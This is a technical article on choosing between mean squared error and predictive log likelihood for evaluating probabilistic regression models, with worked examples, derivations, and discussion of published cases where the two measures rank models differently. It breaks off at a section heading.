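# Mean squared error or predictive log likelihood: choosing a measure for probabilistic regression models

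## What do mean squared error and predictive log likelihood measure?

Regression means predicting a number, such as a price or a temperature, from other information about the case. An ordinary regression model returns a single number, while a probabilistic one returns a probability distribution over the values that number might take. To compare two probabilistic models, analysts usually set some data aside before fitting, use both models to predict it, and score the predictions against the actual outcomes.

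Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the mean of the predicted distribution and the outcome. Predictive log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the outcome. In *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) say that squared error appears to be the most common measure for single-number predictions, and log density the most common for model selection when predictions are distributions. One model can have a better MSE than another but a worse predictive log likelihood, in which case choosing between them requires deciding which measure matters more.

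### A house price as a distribution

The literature review in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) describes the usual way to model house prices: an automated valuation model learns from past sales to predict one price per property, and its developers fit it by minimising a loss such as MSE. In *Estimating granular house price distributions in the Australian market using Gaussian mixtures*, Sijp and Panagiotelis (2024) instead first estimated a distribution of prices that varies with time, location and dwelling type, using a weighted sum of bell curves. They then calculated means, medians and quantiles from that distribution.

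The distribution that a probabilistic regression model gives for an outcome is its *predictive distribution*. A *point prediction* is a single number given as the prediction, such as the mean or median. Anyone who has the predictive distribution can work out any point prediction from it, but they can't recover the distribution from a point prediction. For example, a valuer whose predictive distribution has a mean of $450,000 might be sure of the value to within $10,000 or have hardly any idea of it.

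Sometimes the mean is not a plausible price. Suppose a house will fetch about $400,000 if the council refuses permission for a second dwelling and about $700,000 if the council grants it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The mean is $550,000, but the house will almost certainly not sell for that. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, built a toy dataset with two peaks of this kind and gave it to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. TabPFN's predictive distribution followed the data closely, while its mean typically lay far from the observed points. Yet the main benchmarks for such models, TabArena and TALENT, evaluate them mostly on the accuracy of the mean and leave most of their output ungraded.

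### The two formulas, worked through for three houses

Write $x_i$ for what the model knows about held-out case $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome, and $q(y \mid x_i)$ for the density of the predictive distribution, whose mean is $m_i$. With $n$ held-out cases,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - m_i)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}},$$

$$\text{predictive log likelihood} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(y_i \mid x_i).$$

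Lower values are better for MSE and its square root, RMSE, which is in the same units as the target. Higher values are better for predictive log likelihood, which is measured in *nats* when natural logarithms are used.

If the predictive distribution is Gaussian (the bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the log density is

$$\log q(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \log s - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2},$$

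and the first term is always about −0.919. Here are three invented sales, in thousands of dollars.

| House | Predictive mean | Predictive standard deviation | Sale price | Squared error | Density at sale price | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 310 | 100 | 0.0176 | −4.04 |
| 2 | 450 | 30 | 420 | 900 | 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| 3 | 600 | 50 | 700 | 10,000 | 0.0011 | −6.83 |

For house 2, the log density is −0.919 − log 30 − 900/1,800 = −0.919 − 3.401 − 0.5 = −4.82. The squared errors add up to 11,000, so the MSE is about 3,667 and the RMSE about 60.6, or $60,600. The log densities add up to −15.69, so the predictive log likelihood is −5.23 nats.

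If the prediction for house 3 had the same mean but a standard deviation of 100 instead of 50, the log density there would rise to −6.02 and the predictive log likelihood to −4.96. The MSE would not change, because its formula does not include the standard deviation.

The log likelihood figure means little on its own. Stan's *loo glossary*, a reference page for the statistical software, explains that a log density can be positive or negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Restating the three prices in millions of dollars makes every density a thousand times larger and changes the figure from −5.23 to +1.68, though the predictions are the same. The change of units adds the same constant (log 1,000, or 6.91) to every model's figure, so the *difference* between two models stays the same.

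### Other names for predictive log likelihood

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, treat "test log-likelihood", "predictive log-likelihood" and "test log-predictive" as synonyms. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the same quantity is called negative log likelihood (NLL), negative log predictive density (NLPD) or logarithmic score, usually shortened to log score. Meteorologists also call it the ignorance score. The sign convention for the log score varies. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write it as a reward to maximise, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write it as a penalty to minimise and report that most recent work does the same.

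Expected log predictive density (elpd) is the value that the held-out average would approach with unlimited data. Gelman and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often call it the mean log predictive density. They also define a version that sums over the data points instead of averaging, so a value in the thousands doesn't necessarily mean that the model is poor.

A Bayesian model uses many plausible parameter settings, so its predictive density is the average of the densities under those settings. The predictive log likelihood is the logarithm of that average. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower number whenever the settings assign different densities to the outcome.

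### Scoring rules and propriety

A *scoring rule* is a function that takes a predictive distribution and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel motivate the central requirement with a forecaster who pays a penalty $S(P, y)$ after announcing the distribution $P$ and seeing the outcome $y$. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome follows $Q$. A rational forecaster will announce whatever makes the expected penalty smallest. The rule is *proper* if announcing $Q$ itself always achieves this:

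$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,[S(Q,Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,[S(P,Y)] \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q.$$

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if announcing $Q$ is the only way to get the best expected score. In model comparison, $Q$ is the true distribution and $P$ is the model's. A wrong model can at best tie with the true distribution in expected score under a proper rule, and always does worse under a strictly proper one.

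Some reasonable-looking scoring rules fail this test. Grading a model by its average predictive density, without the logarithm, rewards overstated certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show this with an outcome that follows a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who announces that distribution can expect a density of about 0.28, while one who announces a uniform distribution on a very short interval around zero can expect nearly 0.40. Adding the predicted variance to the squared error, as in one published criterion, also fails the test, because a forecaster gets the best expected result by announcing no spread at all.

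Plain squared error on the predictive mean is proper. If the outcome $Y$ has true mean $\mu$ and the model's predictive mean is $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(Y-m)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu - m)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when $m = \mu$. The true distribution therefore gets the best possible expected score, but so does every other distribution with the same mean, whatever its width or shape, so squared error is not strictly proper. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) lists four common rules for regression, and squared error is the only one that is not strictly proper.

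### Log likelihood and the distance from the truth

The log score is strictly proper, and the proof also gives predictive log likelihood its usual interpretation. Let $p$ be the true density of the outcome for a given input and $q$ the model's. The expected log likelihood is

$$\int p(y)\log q(y)\,dy \;=\; \int p(y)\log p(y)\,dy \;-\; \int p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy.$$

The first term on the right depends only on how noisy the outcome is, so it is the same for every model. The second integral is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from the truth to the model, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. It is the expected log likelihood that one loses by predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true.

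The loss, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is never negative. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = q(y)/p(y)$ and averaging over the true distribution $p$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le 0$, with equality only when $q$ and $p$ agree. The true distribution therefore has a higher expected log likelihood than any other. Averaging over inputs extends the result to regression.

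Suppose the true distribution of house 2's price is Gaussian with mean 450 and standard deviation 30. Four candidate predictions then score as follows.

| Predictive distribution | Expected squared error | Expected log likelihood (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 450, standard deviation 30 (the truth) | 900 | −4.82 | 0 |
| Mean 450, standard deviation 15 | 900 | −5.63 | 0.81 |
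| Mean 450, standard deviation 60 | 900 | −5.14 | 0.32 |
| Mean 460, standard deviation 30 | 1,000 | −4.88 | 0.06 |

Nobody knows $p$ outside invented examples, so the held-out average serves as an estimate of these expectations. Deshpande and colleagues point out that if the held-out cases are independent draws from the true distribution and the expectation is finite, the average converges to the expected value by the law of large numbers, however wrong the model is. They also give an approximate 95% interval, which is the average plus or minus twice the standard deviation of the individual log densities divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For the three houses in the first table, that gives −5.23 ± 1.66. Three cases are far too few to trust the approximation, but the width of the interval illustrates how uncertain the average can be on a small test set.

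The difference between two models' held-out log likelihoods estimates how much closer one is to the truth than the other, because the unknown constant cancels. A single held-out log likelihood does not show how far a model is from the truth, since a poor value may come from a bad model or a noisy target. MSE has the same limitation, with $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ as the constant.

### Calibration and the CRPS

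*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which the events occur. If a model gives 80% intervals for many houses, about 80% of the sale prices should fall inside. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that always predicts the citywide distribution of prices, whatever the house, is calibrated across the city but no use to a buyer. A good predictive distribution is also *sharp*, meaning concentrated. Gneiting and Raftery say the goal of probabilistic forecasting is to maximize sharpness while keeping forecasts calibrated. Proper scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number.

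Predictive log likelihood is not the only strictly proper option. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares cumulative distributions. Let $F(t)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $t$. Once the outcome $y$ is known, the ideal curve is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at $y$, and the CRPS is the area under the squared gap between the two:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge y\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

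A lower CRPS is better, and the score is in the target's units. For house 1 it is about 6.6, or $6,600. If the model predicts a single value with certainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS also improves when the model places more probability near the outcome, whereas the log score depends only on the density at the outcome.

### When every candidate is wrong

The choice of measure matters because real candidates are all wrong somewhere, and the two measures can rank them differently. If one candidate were the true distribution, the choice would hardly matter, because that candidate would have the best expected value on both measures, and log likelihood would single it out given enough held-out data. In the second and fourth rows of the table above, one prediction has exactly the right mean and half the right spread, and the other has the right spread and a mean that is $10,000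 too high. The first has the better MSE (900 against 1,000), but the second has the better log likelihood (−4.88 against −5.63).

More data will not resolve this, because those figures are already expectations. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they see no alternative to choosing the rule with the application in mind. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared current models on 101 regression datasets and found that the ranking changes with the measure. Choosing a measure means deciding which errors matter for the model's intended use.

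## Which parts of a predictive distribution does each measure reward?

MSE and log likelihood can rank two imperfect models differently because they penalize the same mistake differently. To calculate both penalties for a Gaussian prediction, suppose that at some input the outcome $Y$ has true mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, while the model predicts mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The formulas use negative log likelihood (NLL) so that lower is better for both measures.

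### Errors in the mean and errors in the spread

As before, the expected squared error is the noise plus the squared error in the mean, $\sigma^2 + (m-\mu)^2$, whatever the predicted spread $s$.

For a single outcome $y$, the Gaussian NLL is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) + (y-m)^2/(2s^2)$. The outcome enters only through the squared gap $(y-m)^2$, whose expected value is the expression just given. Substituting it gives

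$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\sigma^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) derives the same result for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is twice the Gaussian NLL minus the constant $\log 2\pi$. The formula requires a Gaussian prediction, but it gives the same value for any true distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

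The term $\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)$ penalises width, and minimising it alone would push $s$ towards zero. The other term, the expected squared error divided by twice the predicted variance, shrinks as $s$ grows. Setting the derivative of their sum with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives the best value, $s^2 = \sigma^2 + (m-\mu)^2$. A model with a wrong mean therefore gets its best score by predicting more spread than the outcome has, because the extra variance accounts for the error in the mean.

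A model with the right mean and the right spread has an expected NLL of $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Subtracting that leaves the cost of the model's mistakes:

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2} - \frac12}_{\text{cost of the wrong spread}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(m-\mu)^2}{2s^2}}_{\text{cost of the wrong mean}}.$$

When the true distribution is also Gaussian, this sum is the KL divergence. The penalty for an error in the spread depends only on the ratio of predicted to true spread. The penalty for an error in the mean is half the square of that error, measured in predicted standard deviations. To compare the two, the table lists, for each error in the spread, the error in the mean that would incur an equal penalty if the spread were correct.

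| Predicted spread ÷ true spread | Cost in MSE | Cost in NLL (nats) | Equally costly mean error (true standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 6.11 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.35 |

Getting the spread wrong by about a quarter hardly affects the log score, but predicting a quarter of the true spread worsens it as much as missing the mean by three and a half standard deviations. The log score also penalizes too little spread more than too much. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove this for Gaussian and several other families, and show that the CRPS has the opposite asymmetry. For a standard normal outcome and a forecast with the right mean, doubling the variance worsens the expected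 log score by 0.10 nats and halving it by 0.15, whereas the expected CRPS rises by 0.020 for the doubled variance and 0.014 for the halved one. In data from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub and a retail forecasting competition, forecasters who issued relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the log score as under the CRPS. The asymmetry depends on the family, though. For inverse gamma distributions, the log score penalizes too large a scale more than too small a one.

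### A model that wins on one measure and loses on the other

Let the outcome follow a standard normal distribution. Model A has the right mean but half the right spread. Model B's mean is off by half a standard deviation, and its spread is 10% too large.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predictive standard deviation | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Expected MSE | 1 | 1.25 |
| Expected NLL | 2.23 | 1.53 |
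| of which, cost of the wrong spread | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| of which, cost of the wrong mean | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected NLL after a variance refit | 1.42 | 1.53 |

A has the lower MSE, but B's NLL is lower by 0.70 nats. A loses on NLL only because its standard deviation is wrong. A *variance refit* re-estimates the spread on validation data without changing the means. With plenty of data, it sets each model's variance to its expected squared error, which is 1 for A and 1.25 for B. A's NLL then falls to 1.42, the best any model can do here, so A wins on both measures. B's NLL hardly changes because its old variance of 1.21 was already close to the best one for its mean.

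The original NLL comparison was correct for the models as they stood, since A's probabilities were badly misleading about the chance of large errors. But it did not show that A's fault was easy to repair and B's was not.

### With one fitted spread, the rankings coincide

The refit works this way for any pair of models whose spread is a single constant. Suppose a model predicts Gaussian distributions whose means vary from case to case but whose standard deviation $s$ is always the same. Its average NLL on the held-out cases is

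$$\text{NLL}(s) = \tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\text{MSE}}{2s^2},$$

which is lowest at $s^2 = \text{MSE}$. Putting that value back in gives

$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac12\log(2\pi\,\text{MSE}) + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\cdot\text{MSE}).$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the model with the lower MSE also has the lower NLL. The difference in NLL between two such models is the log of the ratio of their RMSEs. Cutting the RMSE by 10% therefore lowers the NLL by 0.105 nats, regardless of the target's units or noise level.

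In *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts*, Jewson (2003) had earlier proved a related result: likelihood and RMSE rank two normal forecasts the same way if the forecasts have different means but share the same constant spread, $s$. This holds even if $s$ is the wrong size, because the gap in average log likelihood is the difference in MSE divided by $2s^2$, so $s$ affects only the size of the gap. Jewson's proof does not cover models with different spreads, but the formula above does, provided that each spread fits the errors on the cases being scored.

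That condition often fails in practice, because software usually estimates the spread from the training errors. Suppose one model has a training MSE of 0.4 and a held-out MSE of 1.0, while another has 1.1 and 1.2. With spreads estimated from the training errors, their held-out NLLs are 1.71 and 1.51, so the second model has the better NLL despite its worse point predictions. The first model has overfitted, and its predicted spread is much too small for new data.

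When the constant spread fits, log likelihood adds little to mean squared error unless the noise varies predictably or has an unusual shape. In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, Jewson (2003) even argues that RMSE is then a complete measure of a forecast's skill, if the errors are normal. Jewson tests this on a year of daily temperature forecasts for Heathrow airport, made from 51 parallel runs of a weather model. Some of the statistical models adjusted the predicted spread each day according to how much the runs disagreed, but they did no better than a regression with a constant spread. Jewson argues that this was because the predictable part of the day-to-day variation in uncertainty was small. The test covered one station for one year, and other forecasts may well gain more from a varying spread.

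### Separating the two contributions

NLL measures the quality of the means and spreads together, so a better value does not show which of them improved. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, point out that a model can gain log likelihood while its uncertainty estimates get worse. Their example is the original paper on Monte Carlo dropout, a method that gets a predictive distribution from a neural network by switching off random units. The method matched or beat the competing methods' log likelihood on all ten benchmark datasets, but it also had a lower RMSE on nine of them, so its advantage in log likelihood might have come entirely from better means.

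The constant-spread formula gives a rough check on whether a model's predicted spread is useful. Subtracting the reported NLL from $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\cdot\text{MSE})$, with the MSE taken from the reported RMSE, shows how much log likelihood the model's own distributions gain over a Gaussian of the best constant width around the same means. A positive difference means that the spread or shape of the predictions carries useful information. For model A the difference is 1.42 − 2.23 = −0.81, so its predicted spread does harm. The calculation is only approximate when a paper averages RMSE and log likelihood over several splits of the data, as the standard benchmark procedure does.

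Neither measure depends on the source of a model's uncertainty. Lindgren splits the predictive variance into the expected noise around the model's mean and the uncertainty about the mean itself. Only their total enters the log score. A model that overstates the noise and understates the uncertainty about the mean can therefore score as well as one that gets both right. Sluijterman and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the uncertainty about the mean to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

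### Mean errors count for more where the predicted spread is small

So far we have assumed that the noise is the same at every input. When it varies, the two measures also differ in how they weight errors in the mean at different inputs. MSE penalizes an error of a given size equally at every input, whereas Gaussian NLL penalizes it by $(m-\mu)^2/(2s^2)$, so the weight on each squared error is proportional to the precision, $1/s^2$.

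Suppose half the inputs are quiet, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and half are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. The model predicts both standard deviations correctly but gets the mean wrong on one half.

| Mistake | Added MSE | Added NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.1 on the quiet half | ½ × 0.01 = 0.005 | ½ × 0.01/0.02 = 0.25 |
| Mean off by 1 on the noisy half | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 1/200 = 0.0025 |

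MSE penalizes the error of 1 on the noisy half a hundred times more than the error of 0.1 on the quiet half, while NLL penalizes it a hundred times less. The error on the quiet half is one standard deviation, so the model regularly assigns low probability to the outcomes there. The error on the noisy half is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it takes a lot of data to detect. But if the target is an amount of money, the error on the noisy half is still ten times as large in dollars.

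The weights depend on the predicted spread, which may differ from the true one. A model that used a single constant spread for this problem would set it at about 7.1. The mistake on the quiet half would then lower its log likelihood by only 0.00005 nats and the mistake on the noisy half by 0.005, so the two would rank as they do under MSE. Training on log likelihood can also leave the mean poorly fitted wherever the model predicts a lot of noise.

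In a simulation from Lindgren's notes, the outcome's mean falls linearly as the input $x$ increases, while its standard deviation grows from about 0.14 at one end of the test range to 7.4 at the other. Lindgren fitted three models to 20 observations and tested them on 2,000 new ones, many of them outside the range of the training data. The table converts the published Dawid–Sebastiani scores to NLL, and its last column applies the constant-spread formula to each MSE.

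| Model | Test MSE | Test NLL | NLL with the best constant spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, constant spread | 8.29 | 4.09 | 2.48 |
| Linear mean, constant spread | 7.39 | 3.33 | 2.42 |
| Linear mean, varying spread | 6.99 | 1.67 | 2.39 |
| The true distribution | 6.68 | 1.46 | 2.37 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, but the gaps are very different. Letting the spread vary improves MSE by about 5% and NLL by 1.66 nats. The constant-spread model could achieve more than half of that NLL gain, 0.91 nats, with a better choice of constant. Most of the rest comes from letting the spread follow the noise. The MSE values barely reflect these improvements because they consist almost entirely of noise from the high end of the range.

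### Skew, tails and correlation

Most distributions, unlike a Gaussian, have features that their mean and variance don't capture. MSE ignores these features, whereas log likelihood takes all of them into account, provided that the analyst evaluates the density the model actually predicts.

Some published NLL figures do not meet that condition. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) studies models whose predictive distributions can take almost any shape, but reports the NLL of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as samples from the model. The paper describes this as common practice. This figure is equivalent to the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Buchweitz and colleagues note that this score is proper but not strictly proper, since every distribution with the correct mean and variance achieves the same best expected score. It therefore does not reward a model for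 predicting skew correctly.

When a prediction is scored with its real density, the shape of that density can matter a good deal. If the true distribution is not Gaussian, the KL divergence of a Gaussian prediction has a third part, in addition to those due to the wrong spread and the wrong mean. This part remains even when the Gaussian has the right mean and variance. It is 0.42 nats for an outcome with an exponential distribution, such as a waiting time, and 0.07 nats for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. A Gaussian prediction of a Gaussian outcome would also have a divergence of about 0.42 nats if its variance were right but its mean were off by 0.9 standard deviations.

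The 0.07 nats gained from the correct noise shape can reverse a ranking. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 training cases with Laplace noise around a straight line. One of their models had the correct line but assumed Gaussian noise, and the other assumed Laplace noise but had its intercept fixed at 0.45 instead of 0. They fitted everything else by maximum likelihood and tested both models on 395,000 new cases. The Gaussian model had the better RMSE, 1.000 against 1.025, and the Laplace model had the better log likelihood, −1.389 against −1.420. The test set is too large for chance to explain either difference. The RMSEs imply that the Laplace model's mean was typically off by about 0.22 standard deviations, but its better noise shape more than made up for that error in log likelihood.

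When a predictive distribution is skewed, the log score also depends on the direction of an error. Squared error is the same whether the mean is too high or too low by a given amount. Buchweitz and colleagues took Covid-19 death forecasts, which are typically skewed to the right, and shifted them up or down. The log score was worse for an upward shift than for an equal downward one. The effect is extreme when outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Shifting the predicted distribution down by 0.1 from the true one raises the expected NLL by 0.1 nats. Shifting it up by 0.1 makes the expected NLL infinite, because it leaves no density below 0.1, where almost 10% of the outcomes fall. Either shift adds 0.01 to the MSE.

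In the tails, log likelihood depends on how fast the predicted density falls away. Under a Gaussian, the log likelihood of an outcome ten predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean is 50 nats lower than that of an outcome at the mean. The difference is 14 nats under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, and about 10 under a Student $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has even heavier tails. The squared error is the same in all three cases. A model with heavy tails can thus have a good log likelihood on data with a few extreme outcomes, even though those outcomes dominate its MSE.

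When a model predicts several outcomes jointly, the log score also rewards it for getting their correlations right. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) reports both RMSE and a log score because the log score of the joint distribution reflects correlations between outputs and between locations, and RMSE does not. Suppose two standard normal outcomes have a correlation of 0.9. A model that predicts the correct distribution for each but treats them as independent loses 0.83 nats per pair on average in log score, but its MSE is no worse.

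### A small KL divergence does not guarantee an accurate mean

A model can have a nearly perfect log likelihood without having a nearly perfect mean, even though log likelihood covers the whole distribution.

Suppose the outcome is standard normal, and a model predicts it perfectly except that it moves 0.1% of the probability to a narrow lump around 10,000. Wherever outcomes occur, the model's density is 0.999 times the true density, so the KL divergence is $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats. A model with the right mean and a standard deviation 3% too large would have about the same KL divergence. The lump also moves the predictive mean to 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, which is ten standard deviations from the true mean, and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 101. If the lump were at a million instead, the predictive mean would be off by 1,000 and the KL divergence would still be 0.001.

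The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, so it is not sensitive to distance, as Gneiting and Raftery put it. It adds no extra penalty for probability placed very far from the outcome. The mean, however, is a sum of values weighted by probability, so it does depend on how far away that probability is placed.

Swapping the two distributions gives a very different result. If one outcome in a thousand lands near 10,000 and the model predicts a standard normal, the KL divergence is about 50,000 nats. Log likelihood therefore penalizes a model heavily for leaving out outcomes that occur, but very little for adding a small probability of outcomes that don't. The heavy penalty appears only if the held-out data contain one of the rare outcomes, and a test set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing none.

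*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) proves that distributions with a single peak can behave in the same way as the example with a lump at 10,000. The paper studies approximations to Bayesian posterior distributions, but the mathematics applies to any pair of distributions. One of its constructions uses the Weibull family, which describes positive quantities and has a longer tail when its shape parameter $k$ is smaller. In this construction, the truth has shape $k$ and the model has shape $k/2$.

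| $k$ | True mean | True standard deviation | Model's mean | Mean error in true standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 24 | 4.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 199 | 40,320 | 202 | 0.29 |

The error in the predicted mean can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays the same. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate variance either. Huggins and colleagues show that a Student $t$ prediction for a standard normal outcome can have an arbitrarily large variance and still have a KL divergence below 0.12 nats.

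They also prove that KL divergence does not change under a smooth, invertible change of scale, which helps to explain these examples. If a model predicts house prices, its divergence from the truth is the same whether one uses the prices in dollars or their logarithms, but its mean error is not. So a KL divergence alone cannot limit the mean error in dollars, and any guarantee also needs an assumption about how far the predicted distribution extends.

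Gaussian predictions do come with a guarantee. The cost of the wrong mean, $(m-\mu)^2/(2s^2)$, can never exceed the whole KL divergence, whatever the true distribution. It follows that

$$|m-\mu| \le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A divergence of 0.001 nats therefore limits the mean error to 0.045 predicted standard deviations. The limit is loose when the divergence is large, because a wide predicted spread reduces the divergence that a mean error causes. *Scalable Gaussian Process Inference with Finite-data Mean and Variance Guarantees* (Huggins, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) works out this trade-off for two Gaussians. With a divergence of $\delta$ nats, the mean can be off by $\sqrt{e^{2\delta}-1}$ standard deviations of the narrower one. That is 148 standard deviations at 5 nats, but 0.89 at 0.29 nats, the divergence in the Weibull table.

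More generally, according to results that Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues collect, a bound of this form exists exactly when the predicted distribution has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The constant in the bound depends on the distribution. The model with the lump at 10,000 qualifies, but its constant is so large that the bound is useless. So for mixtures and heavy-tailed predictions, a good log likelihood is weak evidence that the predicted mean is accurate. Deshpande and colleagues advise anyone who cares about the mean to use squared error, which measures its accuracy directly.

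## How often do the two measures choose different models?

When one model is much better than another, mean squared error and predictive log likelihood usually both rank it higher. When models are similar in quality, the two measures often rank them differently. Many of these differences arise because a model predicts too much or too little spread, which refitting the variance can correct.

### A reversal caused by a fixed noise level

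Deshpande and colleagues built two pairs of models to show that the measures can disagree. One pair consists of Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown curve as random and use a *kernel* to specify how closely the curve's values at different inputs are related. The training data were 100 points, with inputs $x$ drawn uniformly at random between −5 and 5 and outcomes equal to $\sin(2x)$ plus noise with mean 0 and variance 0.1.

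One model used a periodic kernel, which suits repeating curves, and had its noise variance fixed at 1.6, sixteen times the true value. The other used a squared exponential kernel, which assumes only that the curve is smooth, and its noise variance was not fixed. Deshpande and colleagues chose all the remaining settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the density a model gives the training data after averaging over possible curves.

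On 10,000 test cases, the periodic model had an RMSE of 0.355, not far above the 0.316 that noise alone would produce. The squared exponential model did not fit the wave, and its RMSE of 0.737 was barely better than the 0.760 from predicting zero everywhere. Yet its log likelihood was substantially higher than the periodic model's.

The fixed noise variance explains this result. The periodic model's predictive variance is never below 1.6, so its 95% intervals extend at least 2.5 units either side of its mean, when about 0.6 would match the true noise. At that variance or higher, the constant-spread formula gives a log likelihood of −1.19 or lower. Refitting the variance would reduce it to the model's MSE, 0.126, and raise the log likelihood to −0.38.

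| | Periodic | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Reported RMSE | 0.355 | 0.737 |
| Highest log likelihood with a variance of at least 1.6 (calculated) | −1.19 | – |
| Log likelihood with the best constant spread (calculated) | −0.38 | −1.11 |

After the refit, the periodic model wins on both measures and leads by 0.73 nats on log likelihood.

Deshpande and colleagues comment that optimizing a model's parameters does not necessarily remove the discrepancy, since they fitted all of the squared exponential model's parameters. But a squared exponential kernel can follow a wave like this one from 100 points. The optimizer probably stopped at a poor local maximum, where the model fits the wave as noise, and a different starting point might have given this model a good mean too. The example shows that a large reversal is possible, but a careful analyst would probably not end up choosing between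 these two fits.

### A reversal caused by the shape of the noise

The other pair was tested on data with Laplace noise around a straight line, and the model with the correct line scored worse on log likelihood because it assumed Gaussian noise. The inputs ran from 0 to 25, the true line had a slope of 1 and passed through the origin, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Each model had two free parameters, a slope and a spread.

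Refitting the variance does not help here, because maximum likelihood on 100,000 cases had already given both models the best spread for their assumed noise shape. The Laplace model had the worse RMSE because its intercept was fixed at 0.45. This made its fitted slope slightly too low, so its predictions were about 0.45 too high at one end of the range and 0.22 too low at the other. Scores calculated from these errors match the published figures to within 0.001. The same calculation gives the score of a model with neither fault.

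| Line | Assumed noise | RMSE | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gaussian | 1.000 | −1.420 |
| Intercept fixed at 0.45 | Laplace | 1.025 | −1.389 |
| Correct | Laplace (calculated) | 1.000 | −1.347 |

The wrong line lowers the predictive log likelihood by about 0.04 nats, and the wrong noise shape lowers it by 0.07. If the intercept had been fixed at 0.6 or more, the wrong line would have lowered the log likelihood at least as much as the wrong shape, and the Gaussian model would have scored better on both measures.

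The model with the correct line would also win on both measures if the analyst re-estimated the whole distribution of its errors instead of only their variance. A histogram of the errors would show a Laplace shape, and replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution would raise the model's expected log likelihood to −1.347, the highest possible.

Papers often report both RMSE and log likelihood as default measures of fit. Deshpande and colleagues conclude from the two pairs that, since even these two measures can disagree, log likelihood is not a safe substitute for some other loss that will matter later. They add that the disagreement matters little to someone who cares about log likelihood for its own sake.

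### Rankings of 51 models on 101 datasets

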